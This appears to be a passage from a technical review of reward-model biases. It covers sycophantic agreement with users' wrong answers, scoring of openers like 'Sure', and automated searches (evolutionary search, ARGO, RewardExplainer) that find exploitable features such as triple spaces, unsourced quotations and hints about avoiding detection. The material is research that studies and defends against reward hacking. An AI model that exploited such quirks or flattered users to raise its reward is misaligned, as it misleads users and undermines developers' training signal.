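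Among the ten models, those ranked close together on the original RewardBench leaderboard tended to rank words similarly. The starting language model explained some of the remaining differences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) follows this up in ten leading reward models and attributes differences in the values they express to the language models they started from. If words such as "love" and "freedom" can change places in the ranking between two reward models from one developer, the bonus for "Sure" could also differ between them. A careful measurement on one reward model would therefore provide little evidence about the others.

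The higher scores for common words look like a possible source of a bonus for "Sure", but the effect is less general than it first appears. Positive words tend to be common in English, so a reward model that favoured positive words would seem to favour common ones. Christian and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis while holding each word's positive or negative sentiment constant:

| Question | Models favouring common words | After accounting for sentiment |
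|---|---|---|
| The best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

For the two positive questions, much of the apparent preference for common words was a preference for positive ones. The frequency effect was clearest for the negative question, where positive words make poor answers. The researchers suggest that this effect may be left over from the original language model, which learned to predict common words.

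"Sure" is both common and positive, so either property could raise its score. If frequency were the cause, "Sure" should gain more than the rarer "Certainly", and a neutral word as common as "Sure" should gain just as much.

### Agreement without an agreeable opener

The evidence that reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user is much more direct. Fein and colleagues added "I think the answer is …" to the user's message, filling in either the right answer or a wrong one. The reward model then scored answers that accepted or rejected the suggestion. Every answer began with "The answer is", so the opening words could not have caused any difference in the scores.

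The researchers counted only questions on which the reward model had scored the correct answer highest before the user offered an opinion, so any switch to the wrong answer came after the user's remark. This restriction matters because favoring the user's suggestion may be sensible when a reward model can't identify the correct answer on its own.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedged (points) | Favoured the user's answer when it was wrong | Favoured the user's answer when it was right |
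|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 30.8% | 89.3% |

When the user had suggested a wrong answer, all five models favoured it in a substantial share of cases, from about 24% to 63%. The Allen Institute's model did so more than half the time, despite 79.8% accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. The rate also varied with the type of question. Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the user's wrong answer in 11.7% of cases on PlausibleQA but 51.0% on maths questions.

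Some switches may have causes other than a preference for agreeing with the user. When the user suggested the right answer, Skywork-Llama-8B stopped ranking it first in about 11% of the cases where it had previously done so. Adding a sentence to the prompt seems to change some rankings regardless of what the sentence says, and testing an irrelevant remark of the same length would have shown how many. The Allen Institute's model is stronger evidence of a preference for agreement, because it often lowered the ranking of a right answer when the user contradicted it but almost never when the user supported it.

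Users can also invite agreement on matters of opinion, where there may be no wrong answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues generated 100 questions that express a view, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" A language model wrote a sycophantic and a neutral version of an answer to each question, using Reber and colleagues' double-rewriting method. The researchers gave the pairs to four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, and to three language models acting as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

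The reward models chose the sycophantic version about half the time, as people did, while the judges chose it far more often. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found substantial disagreement between the reward models and people on individual pairs, with the reward models often rewarding flattery where people did not. This can happen even when the overall rates are similar. If a reward model and a group of people each chose the sycophantic answer in half the pairs, but independently of each other, they would disagree on half of all pairs.

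This result is compatible with the strong preference for agreement on factual questions because the two experiments used different standards. An answer that accepts a user's factual error is wrong, but people split evenly over whether they liked the more agreeable reply to a question about modern art, so a reward model that also splits evenly looks normal. The larger gap for the judges matters because developers also use such models to choose between answers. These figures don't isolate the effect of an opening such as "You're absolutely right", because the sycophantic versions could change the wording throughout.

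### Evidence for the word, the tone and agreement

There is almost no evidence that reward models give higher scores for the agreeable word itself. The nearest measurements suggest a penalty instead. In the OpenAssistant model, declarations of certainty scored below plain statements, and in the capital-of-Italy example a short filler opening lowered the score. A bonus is still conceivable, since an automated search by Wang and colleagues found that a leading reward model often favours answers with redundant spaces. On ordinary requests, a small penalty for "Sure," is as plausible as a small bonus.

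The evidence on tone is stronger, but it concerns expressions of doubt. All five reward models penalised a hesitant opening, while no test found that extra confidence scored higher than a plain statement. A test comparing "Certainly" with "I'm not entirely sure, but" would therefore probably show a much higher score for "Certainly", even if adding the word to an answer with no opener didn't raise its score.

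The evidence is strongest for agreement, because the effect appeared in all five reward models while the opening words stayed the same. The effect also seems separate from tone. The model with the smallest penalty for hedging sided most often with mistaken users, and a correction that Fein and colleagues applied to the trained models worked much better for hedging than for agreement.

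## Searching for rewarded features that nobody has listed

Testing a list of openers can only show whether a reward model favours the phrases on the list. A researcher who tests "Sure" and "Certainly" will miss a bonus for a disclaimer, a closing pleasantry or odd spacing between words. Automated searches try to find such features without a list, and one has been tested on a planted bonus for "Sure".

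### Tests with a fixed list

Zhang and colleagues tested six features of style, including the affirmative opening in their "five countries" example. For each feature, they collected 200 answers that had it, made a copy of each without it, and counted how often a scorer preferred the original. A scorer unaffected by the feature should prefer the original about 50% of the time.

| Scorer | Type | Preferred the affirmative version |
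|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Language model acting as judge | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | Language model trained to judge | 85% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | Bradley–Terry reward model | 59.5% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | Model that compares two answers | 47.75% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | Bradley–Terry reward model | 30.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model with several ratings | 28.5% |
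| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | Implicit reward model from DPO | 21% |

The two judges strongly favoured the version with the affirmative opening, while most of the models that score each answer favoured the version without it. FsfairX is the exception, but its preference changed easily when developers retrained it to reduce other biases, producing OffsetBias.

These models are now old, but Wang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model. An affirmative opening lowered its score by 0.48 ± 0.08 points on 512 varied prompts and by 0.86 ± 0.16 points on 64 requests for how-to guides (95% margins of error). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model therefore predicts that people will prefer the version with the opening about 38% of the time on the varied prompts and 30% on the how-to guides.

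The result has two weaknesses. The test had no neutral opener for comparison, so the model may penalise any preamble. The model also took 1.02 points off for exclamation marks on the varied prompts, so some of the penalty could come from openings written as "Sure!", although the rewriters had instructions to leave other formatting alone.

### How the evolutionary search works

Wang and colleagues ran this check to prepare for a search that does not need a list of features. They run the search separately for each of their 20 prompt topics. Six open language models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.

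A language model then reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes features that might explain the order. The researchers first reverse the scores, so the answers that the reward model rated highest appear worst, and they ask for features that are common among low-scoring answers. This steers the proposals towards features that people might dislike. The instructions don't mention reward model biases, because doing so might lead the language model to repeat biases described in its training data. The researchers then merge similar proposals, which leaves 64 candidates for the start of the search.

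Each candidate goes through the paired test used to measure bias strength, including the judge's comparison. This stage uses only one rewriter, GPT-5 mini, which keeps the cost down.

The search keeps each candidate's effect on reward separate from its win rate with the judge instead of adding the two together. It first drops up to 40% of the candidates for having the lowest effect on reward, and then up to 30% for having the highest win rate. From the rest, it selects the candidates that no other candidate beats on both measurements. It repeats this selection among the remaining candidates until it has 16.

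A language model proposes four variations on each of these 16 candidates. The next round selects from the 64 new candidates and the 16 they came from, using a fresh sample of prompts. Four rounds of variation bring the total to 320 candidates per topic, and the last selection leaves 10.

Testing variations of a proposed feature can reveal a real bias that testing only the original proposal would miss. One sampled answer about politics contained a typing error, and the language model proposed "minor spelling or typographical errors" as a feature. Adding such errors lowered the score by 0.40 points, and a variation with repeated words lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spaces between words, raised the score by 0.91, although the judge preferred it in only 22% of pairs. The search then found triple spaces, which raised the score by 0.41, although the judge preferred them in only 3%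 of pairs.

Wang and colleagues compared this design with two others that also tested 320 candidates. Five rounds with four variations each gave the best results, three rounds with eight variations came next, and testing everything in a single round came last. They ran each design only once, so the ranking is tentative.

The 10 survivors from each topic are then validated on new prompts, this time with all three rewriters (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). A candidate passes if, across all three, it significantly raises the reward and loses significantly in the judge's comparisons. Usually zero to five candidates per topic pass. The researchers then remove duplicates and features that people would not mind, and test the rest on prompts not used in the search.

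The final test requires evidence from at least two of the three rewriters. It takes the second smallest of their three p-values, doubles it, and applies the Bonferroni correction. The corrected value must fall below 0.01 for both the reward model and the judge. A single rewriter that happens to improve the answers in some other way therefore can't produce a finding.

### A planted bonus for "Sure"

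A search that finds no bias involving agreeable openers is informative only if it would have detected one. To check this, Wang and colleagues planted biases and tested whether the language model would propose them. They chose three features that a simple text-matching program can detect: an opening filler such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and bulleted or numbered lists.

They used one reward model as both the reward model and the judge. When an answer had the planted feature, they added a fixed amount b to its reward model score and subtracted b from its judge score. They also added random noise to both scores to stand in for everything else that makes answers better or worse. The language model then saw the answers and scores as usual.

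For the affirmative filler, the researchers held b constant and varied the noise. The language model still proposed relevant features when the noise was many times larger than the bonus. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't only propose features that separate high scores from low ones. It may mention "Sure" simply because so many answers begin that way. Such proposals are harmless in a search, since the paired test will reject the bad ones, but the high success rate doesn't show that the model can detect a faint bonus in noisy scores.

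The second experiment tested all three features on topics that differed in how often the answers had them. The language model was most likely to propose a feature when many answers had it and many did not. If nearly every answer begins with "Sure", the model has few answers without it for comparison, and if almost none does, it has few examples of the feature. Each success rate came from only 10 attempts, so the estimates are rough. Five successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 76%.

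The bonus in these experiments was artificial. They show that the first step of the search can propose an agreeable opener, but they provide no evidence that any real reward model favours one. They also skip the later steps of rewriting, selection and judging, which a real opener would have to pass.

### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. Ten met the final standard for both the reward model and the judge. The ranges in the table cover the three rewriters.

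| Topic | Feature | Change in reward | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official without a source | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8–18% |
| The model's consciousness | Explains terms in brackets | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26–39% |
| The model's consciousness | Claims to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11–12% |
| Political opinions | Opens by claiming objectivity "as an AI" | 1.16 to 1.33 | 36–41% |
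| Political opinions | Puts triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praises vigilance as responsible scepticism | 0.24 to 1.05 | 9–36% |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17–26% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encourages gathering evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 11–55% |
| Unethical behaviour | Adds a checklist for reporting it | 0.58 to 2.07 | 12–33% |
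| Unethical behaviour | Describes mistakes that lead to discovery | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21–57% |

One of the ten is the opener "As an AI, I provide objective analysis without personal or political bias." Starting with it raised the score by about 1.3 points on average, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer that version about 78% of the time. A stock opening can therefore substantially raise the score a leading reward model gives. But this opening signals neutrality instead of willingness, and on a question about a politician it also tells the user something about the answer that follows. The result therefore doesn't show whether starting a recipe with "Sure" would raise its score.

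The closing phrase "Hope this helps!" raised the reward model's score on Python debugging questions by 0.88 to 0.96 points, a highly significant effect. It is not among the ten because the judge had to prefer responses without the feature, and it preferred those with the phrase in exactly half of the pairs for every rewriter. Of the features on the list, this phrase is the most similar to an agreeable opener, since it is friendly, short and empty of content.

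Other findings concern compliance and agreement. Many of the original answers to requests for help with unethical behaviour were short refusals. Adding a sentence about the mistakes that get people caught raised the score with two of the three rewriters, even though the answer still opened with a refusal. Praising a conspiracy theorist's vigilance, a mild form of flattery, also raised the score without any set opening words.

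The descriptions can be narrower than the biases they describe. After finding the bonus for unsourced quotations, Wang and colleagues tested a broader feature, specific details about an event that never happened. It added 2.52 points, about twice as much as the quotations. The bonus for claiming objectivity could likewise be part of a wider preference for disclaimers.

The effects also depend on the topic. Triple spaces raised the score by 2.37 points when users asked for support for a conspiracy theory, but lowered it by 3.68 when they asked for a workplace email. A feature that raises the score on one topic may lower it for most of a chatbot's ordinary work.

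### Why agreeable openers are missing

The simplest explanation for the search not finding compliant-sounding openers is that Skywork-V2-8B doesn't give them higher scores. In the direct test, they lowered the score on both sets of prompts, and a search for features that raise the score should discard features that lower it. Their absence from the search results is consistent with the direct test but adds little evidence, because the search could have missed a real bonus in several ways.

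The most serious problem is the judge. In the planted experiment, the researchers made the judge count "Sure" against a response. A real judge might be indifferent to it, as with "Hope this helps!", or might favor it, as GPT-4 Turbo did in nearly nine out of ten pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have different preferences, but if it preferred the friendlier answer even slightly, the search would reject the opener no matter how much it raised the reward. A search for opener bonuses should drop the judge's requirement and rank the candidates by reward alone.

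The search could also miss a small bonus because larger ones rank above it. Only 10 candidates per topic reach validation, and several of the confirmed features add more than a point to the reward. The search could drop an opener that adds 0.2 points early on, even though a policy can use it in almost any answer without inventing a quotation.

Rewriting is another source of error, because the search usually compares a rewritten answer with the original, without the second rewrite that Reber and colleagues recommend. Using three rewriters doesn't help if they all tidy the text in the same way.

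Wang and colleagues argue that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive bias, though they accept that it hasn't found every bias. If this model gave a large bonus to compliant-sounding openings, the search would probably have found it. That conclusion doesn't extend to other models, because they searched only the Skywork-V2 family, and the older models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored affirmative openings very differently from one another.

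### ARGO: turning a reward model into a marking scheme

OpenAI's ARGO, which Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe, produces a written marking scheme that imitates a reward model. A language model acting as judge reads the scheme, called a rubric, and estimates the probability that one answer is better than another. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises

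average of KL(p_RM ‖ p_judge),

where p_RM is the reward model's probability of preferring the first answer, p_judge is the judge's, and KL measures the gap between them. If the reward model gives the first answer an 80% chance and the judge gives it 60%, the gap is about 0.09. If both give 80%, it is zero.

The search for a rubric starts with a language model writing candidates. The judge applies each one to a set of answer pairs, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the more successful ones, and feedback on earlier attempts goes into the instructions for the next round.

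Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The apparent preferences in the rubric for the ordinary users' model include an "affirmative, confident tone confirming the user's hint or perspective", acceptance of the user's premise, and concrete results even when they contain small errors. The rubric for the experts' model includes a warning against validating the user too much and a preference for refusals of under 60 words without repeated apologies.

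The phrase about an affirmative tone combines agreement, confidence and manner, so it is ambiguous evidence for an opener bonus. An answer could satisfy it by confirming what the user suggested, without an agreeable opener. ARGO also never edits an answer to see whether the score changes, so it has the same weakness as comparing the average scores of answers with and without "Sure".

The rubrics also imitate the reward model imperfectly. For the ordinary users' model, rubrics trained on the reward model's scores reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained directly on the users' choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. They also note that a single rubric may be too coarse for a domain with varied tasks. A rubric that is wrong on about a quarter of pairs could easily leave out something as small as an opening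 word.

### RewardExplainer: learning to explain pairs of answers

In a third method, *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. Given a prompt and two answers, the language model names specific behaviours that might have earned the higher score. It first learns from explanations written by GPT-4o. The researchers then test its own proposals by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. Proposals that pass both tests become the preferred examples in a round of DPO, so the language model learns to give explanations that the scores support.

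This training helped. For the reward model FsfairX, 48.4% of the best version's explanations passed both tests, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o and 21.1% for a method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. Since more than half still failed at least one test, a single explanation should count as a hypothesis.

In one example, the prompt gave a statement about FM systems and asked what people use for entertainment. A Skywork reward model gave "FM system" a score of −1.82 and "According to the statement, FM systems" a score of −0.62. The opening phrase seems to add 1.2 points, but the rewriter also corrected the singular to the plural. Deleting "According to the statement" from a longer answer, with no other change in wording, lowered its score by 1.4 points. This is only one prompt, and the phrase doesn't express willingness, but the example shows that a few words of preamble can raise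 a score as well as lower it.

He and colleagues also grouped the explanations for another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, into general preferences. One is for friendly, validating or engaged conversation, which might raise the score of an opener like "Happy to help". Another is for plain answers with little unnecessary commentary, which might lower it. We can't tell the net effect from these descriptions. The researchers also used 50 pairs of answers to identify six behaviours that a policy might exploit, including padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details and a more decisive tone. Agreeable openers are not among the six, though 50 pairs is a small sample.

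They then retrained the reward models by adding each of the six behaviours to the worse answer in a pair. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on knowing the biases.

### Choosing a method

All three methods look for the features a reward model rewards without needing access to its internal activity. Sparse autoencoders need that access because they search for interpretable features in that activity, and Wang and colleagues had less success with them in early experiments.

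| Method | Access to the reward model | Other requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | Scores for newly written answers | Language models to propose, rewrite and judge | Features with measured effects |
| ARGO | Preferences on a fixed set of pairs | Reinforcement learning and a judge | One rubric for a whole domain |
| RewardExplainer | Scores for newly written answers | A rewriter and a trained explainer | Explanations of individual pairs |

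The evolutionary search suits an audit of one reward model on a few topics, because it requires no training and reports the size of each effect. The judge is its largest expense, but a search for opener bonuses could do without one. ARGO is the only option when a developer has stored preferences but can't submit new answers for scoring, and it works well for comparing what two reward models have learned from two groups of users. RewardExplainer takes more work to set up, since each reward model needs its own explainer, but can then explain thousands of new pairs without rewriting each one. Retraining the reward model, as He and colleagues did, also requires its weights.

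For a known opener such as "Sure", minimal pairs take less work and are more precise than any of these methods. A search is more useful for finding phrases to test, and each opener it finds should then be tested with the crossed design.

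## How preference data teach a reward model to favour compliance

A reward model learns from pairs of answers which features tend to be preferred, without any explicit rule favouring compliance or the word "Sure". It also keeps some tendencies of the language model it started from. There is good evidence that preference data teach reward models to favour compliance. Their effect on how reward models score opening words is harder to establish, because compliant answers and refusals usually begin differently.

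### How a word becomes a shortcut

A reward model learns to use any feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones, so a word can become a shortcut if it appears more often in chosen answers and is easy to detect. Opening words are easy to detect because they always come first and take only a few forms, whereas judging whether a recipe will work requires some knowledge of cooking.

The invented counts below cover 330 pairs in which exactly one answer opens with "Sure".

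| The two answers | "Sure" answer chosen | "Sure" answer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The "Sure" answer complies and the other refuses | 175 | 25 |
| Both comply | 65 | 65 |
| All pairs | 240 | 90 |

People chose the "Sure" answer in 73% of these pairs. A reward model that could detect only the word would minimise its loss by giving "Sure" a bonus of ln(240/90), or about 0.98 points. But the word did not influence these people's choices. When both answers complied, they chose the "Sure" answer exactly half the time. A reward model that could also detect compliance would minimise its loss by giving compliance a bonus of ln(175/25), or about 1.95 points, and giving the word no bonus.

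The 130 pairs in which both answers comply make it possible to separate the effect of "Sure" from the effect of compliance. Without them, the two would always occur together, and the data would determine only their combined value of 1.95 points. A model could then fit the data perfectly by assigning all of those points to either one. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which in a simple model would split the points about equally and give "Sure" nearly one point. To teach a reward model to ignore an opener, a dataset therefore needs pairs in which the opener varies but compliance does not.

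A model won't necessarily use a word that is strongly associated with a label. *UNMASK* tested this on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the first sentence contained a word like "always" and the second a word like "never", the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high. Removing these words had no statistically clear effect on either model's predictions, but the test covered only 27 examples. Three other patterns affected BERT's predictions but not RoBERTa's. Counting opening words in preference data can therefore identify only shortcuts that a reward model might use.

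### What people reward

Unlike a word such as "Sure", compliance is often a good reason to prefer an answer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured how much people reward compliance in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants wrote a message, saw answers from up to four chatbots, and rated each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 language models, rated by 1,396 people.

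Chen and colleagues measured features of each answer's text and estimated how each feature related to the rating, comparing only answers to the same message and adjusting for which model wrote them. A one-standard-deviation increase in refusal or disclaimer language was associated with a rating 2.14 points lower. Ratings were 5.56 points higher for the same increase in length and 3.69 points higher for the same increase in relevance to the message. The penalty for refusal language is modest, since the best and worst answers to a message typically differed by 52 points.

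Refusals were also associated with lower ratings later in each conversation, when both answers came from the same model, so a dislike of particular chatbots can't explain the whole effect. The penalty was smaller in conversations about controversial topics, where people may have seen more reason for a model to refuse. The chatbots date from 2023, and some of the refusals people marked down may have been of harmless requests.

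Participants had also said beforehand how important safety and helpfulness were to them in an AI model. On a scale from 0 to 100, safety averaged 80.5 and helpfulness 89.6. But phrases expressing caution had almost no relation to how they rated answers. Chen and colleagues found that these phrases also had almost no relation to how safe people thought an answer was, so the result doesn't show that people didn't mean what they said about safety. A reward model trained on the ratings would learn to penalise refusals but learn little from caveats.

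In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in preference data without choosing the features in advance. They separated the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its annotators express. If both answers in every pair begin with "Sure", for instance, we can't tell from the votes what annotators think of the word.

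Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a public website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. Because the researchers changed the labels and measured the result, this is stronger evidence than a correlation that such votes make models less safe. But users voted on whole answers, so we can't tell from the votes whether they disliked the refusal itself or its apologetic opening.

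### What reward models generalise and what they memorise

A reward model must use these votes to score answers that nobody has voted on. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied which preference pairs reward models get right by applying a general rule and which they get right only after seeing them in training.

The researchers used two datasets of human comparisons, PRISM and COMMUNITY. PRISM supplied about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 users. COMMUNITY supplied about 137,000 pairs from 770 users, and all four answers to each message came from the same model. They drew 25 overlapping subsets from each dataset and trained a reward model on each, always starting from the same one-billion-parameter Llama model. Each user's pairs were all included in 20 of the subsets and all left out of the other five, so a reward model couldn't learn a left-out user's tastes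 from their other votes.

For each pair, the researchers calculated its counterfactual memorization:

CM = average p(chosen beats rejected) when the pair is in the training data − average p(chosen beats rejected) when it is not.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a person preferred a refusal to a complying answer. If the 20 reward models trained on that pair give the refusal an average 85% chance of winning, and the other five give it 35%, the pair's CM is 0.50, and the trained models have learned the pair as an exception. If the person had preferred the complying answer, the two averages might be 90% and 80%, for a CM of only 0.10, because the general rule of favouring compliance already gives the right result. Averages of 20% and 10% would also give a CM of 0.10, so Verhoeven and colleagues analysed the two averages separately as well.

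They then labelled each answer for 84 features, including its complexity, emotion, politeness and sycophancy, and whether it complied. They trained a small neural network to predict the two averages and the CM from the differences between the two answers in a pair, and used a technique called SHAP to calculate how much each feature contributed to each prediction.

The reward models were much more accurate when only the chosen answer complied, fully or partially, and substantially less accurate when only the chosen answer refused. The advantage for compliance appeared both on pairs they had trained on and on pairs they had not. In PRISM, disclaimers and other signs of non-compliance were also associated with high memorisation. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models generalise naturally to complying answers but have to memorise refusals.

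This matters because nearly everything a policy writes during training is new to the reward model. The exceptions the reward model memorised help little with new responses, so it may score a complying answer too highly even where people would prefer a refusal. High accuracy on the training pairs can hide this problem.

Some of the effect may come from length. The same reward models also relied too heavily on length, and the answers they had to memorise in PRISM included very short ones, some only a word long. Refusals are often short too. The analysis included measures of length, but it is hard to accurately separate the effects of two features that usually occur together.

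The sycophancy features played only a small part. One of them, accepting the user's framing without question, was associated with high memorization in both datasets. The reward models did markedly worse on unseen pairs when only the chosen answer had this feature, so they don't seem to have learned a general rule in its favour. By contrast, Fein and colleagues found that larger reward models often favoured a wrong answer that the user had suggested. The two studies measured different kinds of agreement in different models, but together they suggest that a reward model can learn to favour compliance without learning to favour agreement.

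Other factors influenced memorisation more than compliance did. The reward models memorised many pairs in which people strongly preferred one answer, although these should be the easiest to get right by a general rule. Even after a pair is ranked correctly, moving the two scores further apart still reduces the loss. In PRISM, which chatbot wrote each answer also mattered a great deal, because the reward models had learned to favour some chatbots' styles. A chatbot's usual opener could be part of its style, but the analysis doesn't separate the opener from the rest.

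Verhoeven and colleagues warn that these results are associations and don't show what causes a reward model to give a particular score. Each estimate for unseen pairs comes from only five reward models. The finding about refusals comes mainly from PRISM, because the answers in COMMUNITY rarely differed in whether they complied. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions.

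### How much the beginning of an answer reveals

Whether an answer complies is often clear from its first sentence. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the information in preference data lies near the start of the answers. They cut both answers in every pair to the same fraction of their length, trained reward models on what remained, and evaluated them on the original RewardBench. The table gives each reward model's accuracy in per cent.

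| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |

Removing the second half of every answer had little effect on accuracy for two of the datasets and improved it for the third. Keeping only the first quarter lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points.

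The Skywork results fit the idea that refusals are easy to recognise early in an answer. Training on only the first quarter of each answer reduced accuracy from 82.2% to 80.3% on safety questions, but from 80.7% to 59.8% on ordinary chat. The pattern was weaker for the other two datasets, where safety accuracy fell by about 6.5 points.

In another experiment, Qi and colleagues kept even less of each answer, just the first tenth. They trained reward models on UltraFeedback's separate judgements of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Average accuracy was 88% with full answers and 70.5% with the first tenth. Guessing would give 50%, so the first tenth preserved about half of the improvement over chance.

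The first tenth of an answer is still much more text than an opener. In a 200-word answer it is 20 words, of which "Sure," is only one, and the other 19 may already show whether the answer is correct. In the paper's example, the user asks whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and each answer gives its conclusion in the first sentence. The experiment shows that reward models can learn a lot from the beginning of an answer, but it doesn't show how much of that comes from the first word.

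Qi and colleagues trained their reward models on shortened answers, so the models learned to give a score at the point where the text stopped. The reward models in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* had learned from complete answers, and their scores halfway through an answer were close to useless. Because the training differed, the two results don't necessarily conflict.

DPO training also seems to change a model's predictions most near the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues compared a DPO-trained policy with the model it started from, token by token, and found that the two models' predictions differed most in the first tokens and became more alike as the answer continued. DPO's implicit reward sums such differences over the whole answer, so the opening words could affect it disproportionately.

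### Why implicit reward models depend on exact words

An ordinary reward model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so training that raises the score of "Yes, I agree" will usually raise the score of "Sure, that's my view" too. An implicit reward model works directly from the probabilities of the words:

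r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π is the trained language model, π₀ is the model before training, and β is a fixed scale. Raising the probability of "Yes" takes probability away from other words that could have appeared in its place, including "Sure".

In the invented example below, a model gives a one-word answer when asked whether it agrees with a statement, and training teaches it to prefer "Yes" to "No". The update multiplies the probability of "Yes" by e and divides the probability of "No" by e. All the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

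| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 40% | 73% | 0.60 |
| "No" | 30% | 7% | −1.40 |
| "Sure" | 20% | 13% | −0.40 |
| "Nope" | 10% | 7% | −0.40 |

"Sure" and "Nope" have opposite meanings but receive the same reward, because neither appeared in the training pair. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. If all answers are one token long and training doesn't change the internal representations, an implicit reward model does no better than chance at ranking two tokens that were not in its training data. An ordinary reward model can still rank them correctly if its representations capture their meaning.

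The effect can be worse with longer answers. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement, and wrote four answers that agree and four that disagree. They trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement, then tested them on the original answers and on paraphrases.

| Reward model | Accuracy on original wording | Accuracy on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
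| Ordinary | 100% | 100% |
| Implicit | 100% | about 2% |

These are averages over four small language models. An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so training on one set of agreeing phrases had made the implicit reward models score disagreement above agreement when the wording was different.

Another possible explanation is that implicit reward models face a harder task, because the same network must also be able to write good answers. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that requires finding a route through every point of a graph. Their implicit reward model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time but could not produce any, so it had learned to judge answers without learning to write them.

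In a more realistic test on chat data, ordinary reward models were usually more accurate than implicit ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. The implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code, so they seem to be weak specifically at handling changes in wording.

An implicit reward model might therefore reward "Certainly" without rewarding "Of course", so Zephyr's preference against affirmative openings in Zhang and colleagues' test may depend on which phrases the examples used. The agreement experiment does not show which openers people like, because Razin and colleagues decided in advance that agreement would count as the better answer.

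### Apologies in a safety benchmark

Benchmarks can contain the same kind of shortcut as training data, though on safety questions the shortcut favours refusals. The table gives some of *UNMASK*'s results for RewardBench 2. The odds ratio is the odds that an answer with the feature is preferred, divided by the odds for an answer without it.

| Feature | Subset | Odds ratio | Share of these answers preferred |
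|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase, after a prompt about personal information | Safety | 161 | 100% |
| Apologetic language anywhere | Safety | 25.5 | 89% |
| Opens with an apology or refusal | Safety | 15.6 | 78% |
| Contains "let me help you solve this step by step" | Maths | 22.7 | 86% |

The odds ratio of 161 applies only to refusals on one topic, but the broader associations are also strong. A reward model that simply favoured apologies would do well on these questions, but it would also favour false refusals.

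A developer could check for a preference for apologies by removing the apology from the preferred refusals and scoring them again. A good reward model should still rank them first. The developer could also add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where the apologetic answer is worse.

The phrase from the maths subset is closer to an agreeable opener, since "let me help you" expresses willingness. *UNMASK* describes the subset as rewarding "a didactic opener over correctness", but the evidence doesn't support that, because the phrase could be a habit of a chatbot that solves more of the problems. However, in the subset that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features reliably predicted the preferred answer.

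### What a reward model inherits

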